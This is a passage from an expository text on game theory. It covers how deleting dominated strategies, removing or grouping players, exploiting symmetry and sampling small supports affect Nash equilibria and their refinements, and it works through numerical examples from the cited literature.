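Leaving strictly dominates entering and choosing B, which gives player 1 at most 1. In one equilibrium, player 1 leaves because player 2 would choose B. This equilibrium is proper because, when player 2 chooses B, player 1 loses less by entering and choosing B than by entering and choosing A. Entering and choosing B is therefore the more likely mistake, and B is player 2's best reply to it.

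If we delete the dominated row, the only mistake left for player 1 is to enter and choose A. Player 2 should then choose A, and player 1 should enter and get 3. The equilibrium in which player 1 leaves because player 2 would choose B is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is no longer perfect. The deletion arguably improves the prediction. Van Damme points out that player 1 would give up a certain 2 only in the hope of getting 3, and player 2 should realize this.

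### Solutions that are sets

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued in 1986 that a solution should not depend on strategies that rational players will certainly not use. This demand is hard to meet if a solution has to name one strategy for each player. Van Damme shows why with a game in which the second stage is a form of Matching Pennies:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
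| **Enter and choose A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Enter and choose B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 always leaves, because entering pays at most 1, less than leaving pays. Player 2's choice then makes no difference, so any mixture of A and B gives a Nash equilibrium. If we delete the strictly dominated strategy "enter and choose A", A weakly dominates B for player 2. If we delete "enter and choose B", which is also strictly dominated, B weakly dominates A. In the full game, player 2 tosses a fair coin in the only proper equilibrium. Whether a theory recommends A, B or the coin toss to player 2, deleting one of player 1's strictly dominated strategies makes that choice weakly dominated.

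Kohlberg and Mertens therefore let a solution be a set of equilibria, and asked that the solution of the full game contain a solution of the game left after such a deletion. They called a closed set of equilibria stable if every small tremble leaves an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller closed set has this property. In the last game, the set containing only A and B for player 2 is stable, since one of them is a best reply whichever way player 1 is more likely to err. But this set leaves out the coin toss, which is the only equilibrium of the second stage played by itself. Because of such gaps, Kohlberg and Mertens did not consider their definition final. Mertens later added a topological condition on how the equilibria of the games with trembles connect. Under this condition, the solution here must include every mixture of A and B.

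The guarantee holds in only one direction, because the smaller game may have solutions that the larger one lacks. Suppose the earlier game with payoffs of 3 and 1 has no option to leave, but player 1 can publicly burn one unit before it starts. Burning the unit and then choosing B would give player 1 at most 0, while player 1 can average 3/4 without burning anything. So if player 1 burned the unit, player 2 would expect A, and player 1 would get 3 − 1 = 2. Choosing B without burning anything pays at most 1, so player 2 should expect A then too. The only stable outcome is that player 1 burns nothing and gets 3. If we delete the option of burning, which player 1 never uses, the equilibrium in which both choose B becomes stable again.

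### Bystanders

A similar requirement applies to players. Mertens (1992), in *The small worlds axiom for stable equilibria*, considers groups whose members' payoffs do not depend on anyone outside the group. Suppose a stranger bets on whether the two friends from earlier will go to the station or the café, and the bet does not affect the friends' payoffs. The small worlds axiom requires the solutions of the friends' own game to be the same as the solutions of the three-person game with the stranger's part left out.

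Nash equilibrium satisfies the axiom. The stranger cannot change what either friend would gain by switching, so the friends' part of any three-person equilibrium is an equilibrium between them. Any equilibrium between the friends also becomes a three-person equilibrium once the stranger makes a best reply to it. Mertens's revised stable sets satisfy the axiom too. A seminar abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics (2010) combines a version of the axiom with two other requirements: solutions must use only undominated strategies, and each must contain an equilibrium consistent with reasoning backwards from the end of the game. In two-player games without special coincidences in the payoffs, every solution that meets all three requirements is a stable set in Mertens's sense.

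### Refinements after weak dominance

Weak dominance deletes more, so it disturbs perfect and proper equilibria more. Koriyama and Núñez (2013), in *Hybrid Procedures*, ask what happens if an analyst first deletes weakly dominated strategies and then looks for perfect or proper equilibria in what remains. At least one perfect equilibrium of the smaller game is always perfect in the original, whatever the order of deletion. Others may not be, as in this game:

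| | L | C |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **M** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The only perfect equilibrium is T with L. If we delete M, player 2 gets 1 from either column, so T with C also becomes perfect, and player 1 gets only 1 from it.

In a two-player game, if we delete all weakly dominated strategies at once in each round, including dominated mixed strategies, every perfect equilibrium of the final game is also perfect in the original. The proof uses the fact that the perfect equilibria of a two-player game are exactly the Nash equilibria in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

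With three players, deleting strictly dominated strategies can add perfect equilibria. In one of Koriyama and Núñez's examples, players 2 and 3 each have a strictly dominated option. Player 1's choices T and M are equally good if neither of them uses it, T is better if exactly one does, and M is better if both do. One small mistake is much more likely than two independent ones, so only the equilibrium with T is perfect. After we delete the dominated options, player 1 gets the same from T and M, and both equilibria are perfect.

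Proper equilibria are less predictable still. Koriyama and Núñez give a game in which every order of deletion leads to the same single outcome, yet that outcome is not proper:

| | L | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M** | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **T** | 2, 3 | 0, 4 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 3 | 1/2, 4 | 1/2, −1 |

Column L strictly dominates C. Without C, M weakly dominates the other two rows, and player 2 then prefers L to R, so the players choose M and L and get 2 each. In the full game, however, if player 1 almost always plays M, R gives player 2 less than C does, so C is the more likely mistake. T earns more than M against C, so player 1 should not play M almost always. In every proper equilibrium, player 1 plays M between 4/5 and 5/6 of the time, and player 2 gets between 13/6 and 11/5 instead of 2.

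The problem arises in the L column, where player 1 always gets 2 but player 2's payoff depends on the row. Koriyama and Núñez prove that deletion does lead to the outcome of a proper equilibrium if it can reduce the game to a single outcome and the game meets a condition due to Marx and Swinkels. Roughly, the condition is that whenever a player is indifferent between two strategies, everyone else is too. Many voting games meet it because voters care only about who wins.

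### Repeating the game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3. Cooperating is strictly dominated, so we can delete it without changing the equilibria. Now suppose the two players play the game repeatedly, and a payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. Each plans to cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever.

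Each player plans to cooperate until someone defects, and to defect from then on. Cooperating in every round is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 now and 1 in each later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. These plans are then an equilibrium that gives each player 2 per round. If we delete cooperation before repeating the game, the players can only defect, and each gets 1 per round.

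This does not contradict the theorem on strict dominance. Cooperating is dominated in a single round, but the plan to cooperate until someone defects is not dominated in the repeated game, where it is a best reply to itself. Deleting cooperation from every round removes infinitely many plans without checking whether they are dominated. The deletion would be harmless if both players knew which round was the last. Then, in the last round in which anyone might cooperate, a player would gain by defecting and lose nothing later, since everyone would defect afterwards anyway.

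A move that nobody makes can still matter as a threat. Suppose that each player can also wreck a round, which gives the wrecker −2 and a player who does not wreck −1. Wrecking is strictly dominated by defecting. But if both players threaten to wreck every round after a defection, a defector gets 3 once and at most −1 in each later round. Cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game whenever 2 ≥ 3 − 4δ, that is, when δ is at least 1/4. Players might doubt the threat, because carrying it out hurts the punisher too, but the equilibrium doesn't require the threat to be credible. Deleting the wrecking move removes this cooperative equilibrium when δ is between 1/4 and 1/2.

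The equilibrium that survives the deletion of cooperation is also a doubtful prediction for patient players. Norman (2018), in *Inefficient Stage Nash is not Stable*, finds that in infinitely repeated games between two arbitrarily patient players, strategies that at some point settle into an inefficient pure equilibrium of the single round are not stable in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense. Always defecting is therefore not stable. Neither is cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever, because the punishment is that same inefficient equilibrium. Norman also finds that a set of strategies resembling a forgiving form of tit-for-tat contains a stable set.

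### Commitment

Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016) shows that a dominated strategy can help a player who moves first and cannot take the move back.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Player 1's strategy U strictly dominates D. If we delete D, player 2 chooses L and player 1 gets 1, as in the only Nash equilibrium of the full game. But if player 1 can commit to D and player 2 sees this, player 2 chooses R and player 1 gets 2. Merely announcing D would not work, because player 1 would earn one unit more by switching to U whatever player 2 did, and player 2 would expect the switch.

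Player 1 does better still by committing to a mixture. If player 1 plays D with probability *p*, player 2 gets 1 − *p* from L and *p* from R, so R is a best reply when *p* is at least 1/2. Player 1 then earns 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p*, which peaks at 2.5 when *p* = 1/2. Player 2 is indifferent at that point, and 2.5 is player 1's payoff if player 2 chooses R. The usual solution for such games, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, breaks ties in the leader's favour by definition, as *Pure or Unstable* (2026) explains. Without this assumption, player 1 can still get as close to 2.5 as they like. For example, playing D 51% of the time earns 2.49.

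Player 2 must see the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If player 1 tossed the coin first and then committed to the result, player 2 would reply to U with L and to D with R, and player 1 would get 1.5 on average.

Deleting a leader's strictly dominated strategies can remove a useful commitment, because dominance holds the other players' choices fixed, while a commitment is meant to change them. Deleting the follower's strictly dominated strategies is safe, since they are never best replies to any commitment. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception to the problem with the leader's strategies, because by the minimax theorem committing to an optimal mixture neither helps nor hurts.

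There is also less need to shrink these games, because the leader's best mixture can be found quickly even when the Nash equilibria are hard to compute. For each of the follower's strategies, a linear program finds the best mixture among those to which that strategy is a best reply, and the leader picks the best of the results.

### Assuming that play itself stays the same

Some recent work relies on deletion for a stronger purpose than finding equilibria. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each chooses whether to raise an army and whether to claim the desert or yield it.

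| | Army, claim | Army, yield | No army, claim | No army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, claim** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, claim** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army strictly dominates not raising one. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission it trusts, but neither parliament can predict whether the commissions will end up at war. The parliaments can agree on new instructions that require each commission to choose between the two options without an army and to treat the outcome in which both claim as if it were worth −3 to each country. The commissions then face a game with the same payoffs as the game between the two options with an army. If they would have gone to war in the original game, they now both claim without armies, and each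 country actually gets 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome has the same payoffs as its counterpart in the original game.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every player at least as well off however the commissions would have played. The agreement consists of strictly dominated strategies, so an analyst who deleted them from the parliaments' options would never find it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, find further examples by letting players also promise payments to each other. In one, an agreement uses a dominated option to concede because it produces a large payoff for the players to share.

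The argument assumes two things about how the commissions would play. First, removing strictly dominated strategies does not change their play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the strategies and in a positive affine change to each player's payoffs. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) states the second assumption cautiously. When strategies can be matched up in more than one way, the assumption allows any of the matches for each player separately. It therefore gives no prediction for the two friends choosing between the station and the café.

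The theorems about equilibria don't imply either assumption. They show that two games have the same set of equilibria, while the assumptions are about which outcome the players reach. After we delete the options without an army, the desert game has three equilibria. In two of them one country claims and the other yields, and in the third each claims with probability 1/4. Commissions could play one of these in the full game and another in the reduced game without contradicting any theorem. They might also not play an equilibrium at all, and in experiments some people choose dominated strategies.

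The refinements above show that a change in play need not be foolish. Players who accept any equilibrium that survives some pattern of trembles could settle on r2 with c2 in the three-by-three game, but would have to abandon it once r3 and c3 were removed. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) regard choosing among equilibria as "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem", so they prefer to assume a relation between games instead of predicting play in each one. The assumption is easiest to defend when we know how the representatives decide. If they are committees or programs that always delete strictly dominated strategies and then apply a fixed rule that ignores names and payoff units, both assumptions hold by construction.

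## Can players be removed or grouped?

Every extra player multiplies the number of strategy combinations, so removing players can shrink a game faster than removing strategies. We can remove a player without changing the equilibria if the player's choices make no difference to anyone. If every player makes a small difference, we can let one player represent several, but the answer will be approximate.

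### Players who affect nobody

Kaneko and Liu (2015), in *Elimination of Dominated Strategies and Inessential Players*, call a player inessential if changing that player's strategy never changes anyone's payoff, including the player's own, so all of the player's strategies are duplicates. The stranger who bets on where the two friends will meet is not inessential, because the bet changes the stranger's own payoff.

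Players who cannot affect their own payoffs may still matter to others, as in this game, which Kaneko and Liu take from Hervé Moulin:

| | c1 | c2 |
|---|---|---|
| **r1** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **r2** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each player's choice decides what the other gets, so neither is inessential.

In Kaneko and Liu's main example, a girl can go to meet either of two boys, at a boxing arena or a cinema. Each boy chooses between the same kinds of place. If she goes to meet the first boy, the payoffs to him and to her are:

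| | Girl: arena | Girl: cinema |
|---|---|---|
| **First boy: arena** | 15, 10 | 5, 5 |
| **First boy: cinema** | 5, 5 | 10, 15 |

The second boy then gets −10 if they meet and −5 if they miss each other, whatever he does. If she goes to meet him instead, she gets at most 2. Both of her strategies for meeting him are strictly dominated, since going to meet the first boy always gives her at least 5. Once we delete them, the second boy's choice affects nobody's payoff, so we can remove him. This leaves the two-player game in the table.

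In each round of the general procedure, we delete strictly dominated strategies and then remove inessential players. We stop when there is nothing left to delete or remove. Deleting strategies can make further strategies dominated and further players inessential. Removing inessential players can make other players inessential but cannot make further strategies dominated, because it changes no comparison between strategies. In one of Kaneko and Liu's examples, 100 onlookers form a chain in which each can only encourage the one before. They become inessential one at a time, so the procedure takes 100 rounds to reach the same two-player game.

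Kaneko and Liu prove that every order of deletion and removal ends in the same game, and that deleting and removing everything possible in each round takes the fewest rounds. The procedure creates no false equilibria. To recover the original game's equilibria, we take each equilibrium of the final game and let the removed players do anything that was still open to them when we removed them. The two-player game has two pure-strategy equilibria, one with both players at the arena and one with both at the cinema. The second boy has two possible actions in each, so the original game has four.

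The words "still open to them" matter. Suppose the second boy could also stay at home and get −20 whatever happened. That option would be strictly dominated, so no equilibrium of the original game would use it, and we would delete it before removing him.

Few real players are exactly inessential. If a player can change their own payoff by at most δ, we can fix that player's strategy and solve the game among the others. Any equilibrium we find is a δ-equilibrium of the original game, because the others face their true payoffs and the fixed player could gain at most δ by switching. But this method misses any equilibrium in which that player uses a different strategy.

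### Letting one player choose for a group

In a market with many traders, each trader has a small effect but their combined effect is large, so we cannot simply drop any of them. Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2005), in *Approximate strategic reasoning through hierarchical reduction of large symmetric games*, faced this problem with an eight-player trading competition. Their 35 strategies gave 118 million combinations, each of which needed about two hours of simulation.

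Hierarchical reduction divides the players into equal groups and lets one player choose for each group. Four groups of two leave 73,815 strategy combinations, and two groups of four leave 630. Ten months of simulation covered 1,775 of the 73,815 and 467 of the 630. The method relies on payoffs changing smoothly with the number of opponents who use each strategy, so a player earns about the same against three users of a strategy as against four.

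Wellman and colleagues tested grouping players on an auction with a known solution. Each bidder privately values an item at a random amount between 0 and 1 and bids a fixed fraction of that value. The highest bidder wins and pays their bid. In equilibrium, bidders bid 1/2 of their value when there are two of them and 3/4 when there are four. If the four bidders are grouped into two pairs, each controlled by one player, the equilibrium fraction is 2/3. This is too low because a player who raises both bids in a pair is partly bidding against themselves. Still, if all four bidders use 2/3, one of them can gain only about 0.0017 by bidding more, compared with about 0.017 if all four use 1/2.

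The same flaw can be much more serious. Suppose 15 people each decide whether to pay 1 into a project, and every payment gives each of the 15 people 0.4. Paying in costs a person a net 0.6, so nobody pays in the only equilibrium. If we form three groups of five, a group that pays in gives each of its members a net gain of 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1. Paying in is now strictly dominant, so everyone pays in the reduced game's only equilibrium, which is not an equilibrium of the original game.

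Wiedenbeck and Wellman describe similar failures in games where players build links to form a network. These failures occur because the reduced game contains no information about what one player could gain by being the only one to switch strategies.

### Keeping each player's own choice

Wiedenbeck and Wellman's deviation-preserving reduction lets each player in the reduced game control a single player of the original. The opponents stand for everyone else in equal shares. If we reduce 15 players to three, each player has two opponents, who stand for seven players each. The analyst looks up payoffs as follows:

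| Payoff in the reduced game | Combination to simulate in the original |
|---|---|
| **To *s*, facing *a* and *b*** | 1 on *s*, 7 on *a*, 7 on *b* |
| **To *a*, facing *s* and *b*** | 7 on *s*, 1 on *a*, 7 on *b* |
| **To *s*, facing *s* and *a*** | 8 on *s*, 7 on *a* |
| **To *s*, facing *s* and *s*** | 15 on *s* |

The first two rows describe the same meeting of three players, but they need separate simulations because each player sees a different crowd.

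With 15 strategies, two opponents can choose the same strategy in 15 ways and different ones in 105 ways, for a total of 120. Multiplying by the player's own 15 strategies gives 1,800 combinations to simulate instead of 77,558,760, which cuts the computing time from two years to half an hour. Hierarchical reduction to three players would need only 680. A variant of the deviation-preserving method needs 1,695 because it uses one simulation for both an 8–7 split and the matching 7–8 split.

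An outcome in which all players use the same pure strategy is an equilibrium of the reduced game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the original. If everyone uses *s*, each player's reduced payoff is the original payoff when all 15 play *s*. If one player switches to *t*, that player's reduced payoff is the original payoff for playing *t* while the other 14 play *s*. These are the payoffs that decide whether "everyone on *s*" is an equilibrium.

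### Why mixed equilibria are only approximate

When players mix, the number of opponents choosing each action varies more in the reduced game than in the original. If each of 14 opponents picks *a* with probability one half, the number choosing *a* is usually close to seven, and all 14 choose it only once in 16,384 times. If two opponents stand for seven players each, the number can only be 0, 7 or 14, and it is 14 a quarter of the time.

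Letting each remaining opponent stand for several causes no error if payoffs are linear in the number of opponents on each strategy, because the average share of opponents on each strategy is the same in both games. Curved payoffs cause errors. Suppose 15 commuters choose between a train, which always pays 1/2, and a road, which pays 1 − (*k*/14)² when *k* of the others drive. If each drives with probability *q*, the average of (*k*/14)² is *q*² + *q*(1 − *q*)/14 in the full game and *q*² + *q*(1 − *q*)/2 in the three-player reduction, where each of the two opponents stands for seven commuters. In equilibrium this average must equal 1/2, so commuters drive 69.6% of the time in the full game and 61.8% in the reduced one.

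If all 15 commuters followed the reduced game's answer, one of them could gain about 0.039 by always driving. Reducing to eight players instead of three, so that each opponent stands for two commuters, gives 68.5%. More players are also needed when an equilibrium mixes many strategies, since three players can never use more than three strategies at once.

### How well the reductions work

Wiedenbeck and Wellman compared the methods on games small enough to solve in full, mostly with 12 players and six strategies. They used 250 games from each of three classes. In congestion games, the payoff from using a facility falls as more players use it. In local-effect games, payoffs also depend on how many players choose neighbouring options. The third class came from simulations of credit networks, in which players decide whom to lend to. For each game they computed one symmetric equilibrium of the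 full game and one of each reduced game.

The next table compares hierarchical reduction to four players with deviation-preserving reduction to three, since both need 126 simulated combinations here. "Wrong strategies" is the average number of strategies that one equilibrium uses and the other does not. "Distance" is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two equilibria's probabilities.

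| | Hierarchical: wrong strategies | Deviation-preserving: wrong strategies | Hierarchical: distance | Deviation-preserving: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Congestion** | 1.05 | 0.17 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| **Local effect** | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| **Credit network** | 3.72 | 1.64 | 0.860 | 0.690 |

The deviation-preserving method is clearly better in the first two classes. Neither method locates the equilibrium well in credit networks, where a distance of 0.69 is equivalent to moving almost half the probability from one strategy to another. Part of that distance may arise because a game has several equilibria and the two computations reached different ones. With six players in the reduced game, hierarchical reduction came closer than the deviation-preserving method in this class, at 0.467 against 0.564.

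A more useful measure is how much a player could gain by switching strategies if everyone in the full game used the reduced game's equilibrium. In every class, this gain was smaller with the deviation-preserving method than with the closest-sized hierarchical reduction that needed at least as many simulations. The difference was not statistically significant in two of these comparisons.

Deleting dominated strategies after reducing the number of players is risky, because the reduced game has fewer combinations of opponents' strategies, so a strategy can be dominated there but not in the full game. No strategy was dominated in the full credit-network games, but deletion removed many strategies after a reduction to two players. A deviation-preserving reduction to four players almost eliminated the problem.

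These results guarantee nothing about a new game. Wellman and colleagues had already warned that an equilibrium of a hierarchically reduced game may be arbitrarily far from one in the original. The 2024 survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* gives the same warning about player reduction in general, but describes the deviation-preserving method as reasonably accurate in a range of natural games.

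Wiedenbeck, Yang and Wellman (2018), in *A Regression Approach for Modeling Games with Many Symmetric Players*, fit each strategy's payoff as a smooth function of how many players use each strategy. This keeps the full number of players and can use any simulated combination, while the deviation-preserving method uses only one strategy's payoff from each. In 120 random games with 33, 65 or 129 players, their best version estimated payoffs more accurately than the deviation-preserving method at every size, even though they had chosen the player numbers to suit that method. Their version needed plenty of data on combinations in which a strategy has no users or only one, because most equilibria use few strategies.

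### Replacing the crowd with a population

Another approach keeps one representative player and replaces everyone else with the proportions of a very large population that choose each action. The result is called a mean-field game. For the 15 commuters, this ignores chance variation in the number of drivers and gives *q*² = 1/2, so each drives 70.7% of the time. The true figure for the original game is 69.6%. At 70.7%, a commuter could gain about 0.010 by switching to the train, roughly a quarter of the gain under the three-player reduction.

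Recent work extends this idea to players who are not identical. Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, average the players of a game played over time into one representative player. They prove that an equilibrium of the averaged game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, with an error of order 1/√*N* + α + β for *N* players. α is the largest difference between any player and the average in how their situation changes over time, and β is the largest such difference in payoffs. Adding players reduces the 1/√*N* term but not α or β.

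If the players differ widely, several representatives work better than one. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, consider competing firms with different costs. An analyst could sort the firms into groups and treat each firm as having its group's average costs. Larger groups behave more like a population, but smaller ones contain firms that are more alike. Cont and Hu bound the errors from both approximations and choose the grouping that minimizes the bound. When there are very many players, choosing the grouping is closely related to K-means clustering, a standard way of sorting data points around a few averages.

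Their bound applies to the average gain from switching, so an average of 0.01 among 100 players could still allow one player to gain as much as 1. In *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, Diete and Touzi (2026) prove the stronger result that, when players are symmetric, the possible gain becomes small for every player, whatever their starting characteristics.

### Using symmetry without losing accuracy

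Exact symmetries can shrink a game without approximation. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies ways of relabelling players and strategies that leave all payoffs unchanged. In Matching Pennies, one such relabelling turns player 1's heads and tails into player 2's heads and tails, and player 2's heads and tails into player 1's tails and heads.

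Nash proved in 1951 that every game has an equilibrium that none of its symmetries change. Such an equilibrium gives equal probability to all strategies in the same orbit, which is a set of strategies that the symmetries turn into one another. We can therefore replace each player's strategies within an orbit with a single strategy that mixes them equally. The four strategies in Matching Pennies form a single orbit, so in this equilibrium each player chooses heads or tails with probability one half.

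Symmetry thus gives proportions for merging strategies without first solving the game, which is what Liu asked for. The merger passes the general test as long as the players' mixtures respect the symmetries. Relabelling then leaves everyone's play unchanged, so a player's strategies in the same orbit all earn the same and none earns more than the merged strategy. This argument does not apply to the false equilibrium in which player 2 always shows heads, because that equilibrium does not respect the symmetries.

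This reduction can lose equilibria that the players would prefer. Suppose two people each name a colour and win only if they match. Each gets 10 for matching on red and 12 for matching on yellow, blue or green. The last three colours are interchangeable, so the reduced game has two options, choosing red or mixing equally among the other three. If both players mix, they match a third of the time and get only 4 each on average. The reduced game leaves out the three equilibria in which each player gets 12. It may still predict well how strangers play when they cannot agree on a colour beforehand, but not how people play when they can.

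How much computing time this saves depends on the number of orbits. Tewolde and colleagues show that a two-player game with few orbits can be solved quickly, because an algorithm only has to try sets of orbits. With 20 strategies per player and five orbits, it tries at most 32 sets instead of about 1.1 trillion pairs of supports. A few symmetries that leave many orbits do not help much in the worst case, and finding the symmetries can be hard.

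In two-player zero-sum games, we can find an equilibrium that respects every symmetry without first finding the symmetries. We choose the equilibrium with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which a fast algorithm can compute. If a symmetry changed this equilibrium, the relabelled version would be another equilibrium with the same sum. Because the game is zero-sum, the average of the two would also be an equilibrium, and its sum of squares would be smaller, contradicting our choice.

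In other games, requiring an equilibrium to be symmetric can make it harder to find. If all players receive the same payoff, the highest entry in the payoff table is an equilibrium, and we can find it by reading the table once. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium that respects given symmetries in such games is CLS-complete, which means it is as hard as the general problem that gradient descent solves by improving a solution in small steps.

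## Can a small part of a large game be enough to solve it?

In the three-by-three game, two strategies per player were enough to solve the whole game, although no strategy was dominated. Every two-player zero-sum game has a part like this, but sometimes that part is the whole game. If we accept a small error, a tiny part of a very large game is always enough, even when the game is not zero-sum. Finding that part is often harder than showing that it exists.

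### Square parts of zero-sum games

Shapley and Snow proved in 1950 that every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies contains a part with as many rows as columns that determines the game's value and an optimal strategy for each player. Within that part, player 1's optimal mixture earns exactly the value in every column, and player 2's loses exactly the value in every row. Once we know the part, we can find the value and both strategies by solving linear equations.

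In the card-guessing game from earlier, the part consists of the three cards and the three plans that player 2 uses. Let player 1 pick cards 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and let *v* be the value. Each plan must cost player 2 exactly *v*:

- 1-3-2: *p*₁ + 3*p*₂ + 2*p*₃ = *v*
- 2 first: 2*p*₁ + *p*₂ + 2*p*₃ = *v*
- 3-1-2: 2*p*₁ + 3*p*₂ + *p*₃ = *v*

The probabilities also add up to 1, which makes four equations for four unknowns. The solution is 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, with a value of 9/5.

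A square part of a game can't have more rows or columns than the full game, so neither player needs more strategies than the smaller of the two players' strategy counts. If player 1 has ten strategies and player 2 has a million, player 2 needs at most ten.

To see why, suppose player 1 has an optimal mixture that uses more rows than the game has columns. We can assume that the value *v* is not zero, since adding a constant to every payoff changes no optimal strategy. The used rows outnumber the columns, so they are linearly dependent, and we can shift weight among them without changing player 1's average payoff in any column. Every used row earns *v* against player 2's optimal strategy, so the shift changes player 1's payoff against that strategy by *v* times the net probability added. That change is zero and *v* is not, so the shift adds as much probability as it removes. We continue the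 shift until one row's probability reaches zero, and repeat until the mixture uses no more rows than there are columns.

Raghavan gives the full theorem, which covers every extreme optimal strategy, meaning one that is not a mixture of two other optimal strategies. Each pair of extreme optimal strategies, one for each player, comes from some square part of the game, so a game has finitely many of them. Trying every square part quickly becomes impractical as games grow, since a game with 20 strategies per player has about 138 billion. The simplex method for linear programming avoids this by moving from one extreme solution to a better neighbouring one until no neighbour is better.

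If both players have a million strategies, the square part in the theorem can be as large as the whole game, and in some games no smaller part is enough. Suppose player 1 picks one of a million numbers and player 2 wins one unit by guessing it. Each player's only optimal strategy is to choose every number with equal probability.

Games whose payoffs have a simple structure need far fewer strategies. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, prove that if each player's payoff table has rank *k* or less, some equilibrium uses at most *k* + 1 strategies per player, however many strategies there are. A table has rank at most *k* if each entry is a sum of *k* products, each multiplying a number that depends only on the row by one that depends only on the column. For example, if every payoff is a sum of two such products, three strategies per player are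 enough for an equilibrium. The result also holds outside zero-sum games. If the payoffs are only within δ of low-rank tables, an equilibrium of the simpler game is a 2δ-equilibrium of the original, by the earlier bound.

### Equilibria from a small sample

An exact solution to the guessing game with a million numbers requires all of them, but player 1 loses little by using fewer. If player 1 picks from 100 numbers with equal probability, they are caught at most 1% of the time.

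Lipton and colleagues prove that every large two-player game has an approximate equilibrium that uses relatively few strategies. Suppose each player has at most *n* strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For any Nash equilibrium and any whole number *k* of at least 12 ln *n* / ε², there is an ε-equilibrium in which each player mixes equally over a list of *k* strategies from the Nash equilibrium's support, with repeats allowed. Each player's payoff is within ε of their payoff in the Nash equilibrium.

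If each player has a million strategies and ε = 0.1, *k* is 12 × 13.8 / 0.01, or about 16,600, which is less than 2% of the strategies. Because the formula uses the logarithm of *n*, a game with ten million strategies needs only about 2,800 more draws. Greater accuracy raises *k* much faster, since halving ε quadruples it. With a million strategies, the formula stops being useful once ε falls below about 0.013, because *k* is then more than a million.

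The proof draws the lists at random. We draw *k* strategies for each player from that player's equilibrium mixture and let the player use the list equally, so a strategy drawn twice gets twice the probability. The new strategies form an ε-equilibrium if two things happen:

1. Each player's payoff is within ε/2 of the equilibrium payoff.
2. No strategy earns over ε/2 more against the opponent's list than it earned against the opponent's equilibrium mixture.

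In the equilibrium, no strategy earned more than the equilibrium payoff. So after the sampling, no strategy earns more than that payoff plus ε/2, which is at most ε more than the player now gets.

Both conditions concern averages of many independent draws, which are rarely far from their expected values. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, limits the chance that a given strategy breaks the second condition to e^(−*k*ε²/2). With a million strategies and the *k* above, that is one in 10³⁶, so the total probability of failure is negligible even over two million such chances. The first condition fails with probability at most 8e^(−*k*ε²/8), or about eight in a billion. A random sample therefore almost always meets both conditions, so a sample that meets them must exist.

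The 12 in the formula is larger than necessary for these numbers. With 3,000 draws per player, the same two bounds already add up to less than 1, which is enough to prove that a suitable pair of lists exists.

Althöfer and, independently, Lipton and Young had used the same sampling idea for zero-sum games in 1994. Althöfer also showed that the logarithmic bound cannot be improved. The result for general games is more surprising because their equilibria are much harder to compute.

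If we only want to reproduce the payoffs of an equilibrium, we need even fewer strategies. Lipton and colleagues show that 5/ε² draws are enough for a game of any size, or 500 for ε = 0.1. These strategies may not be close to an equilibrium, because a player might gain a lot by switching to one that was not drawn. Lipton and colleagues suggest that players could sign a treaty to use only the drawn strategies and watch each other for violations.

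With more players, their formula grows with the square of the number of players, so it is useful only when there are few players. In *Simple approximate equilibria in large games*, the number of draws per player grows only with the logarithm of the number of players plus the logarithm of the number of strategies.

### Searching for the sample

The proof samples from an equilibrium, so we can't use its sampling step to find one. Liu raised the same difficulty about merging strategies. But the proof does limit our search to pairs of lists of length *k*, and we can check every pair. To see whether a pair's two mixtures form an ε-equilibrium, we only need to compare each player's payoff with the payoff from each of their pure strategies.

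The number of steps is about *n* to the power of some constant times (log *n*)/ε². This is called quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. In practice, the search is impossible for large games. With a million strategies, ε = 0.1 and 16,600 draws, the number of pairs of lists has more than 73,000 digits. Searching all pairs of supports would be worse, since their number has about 602,000 digits.

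Few natural problems are known to need quasi-polynomial time. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), this initially made researchers optimistic that a polynomial-time method existed for every fixed ε.

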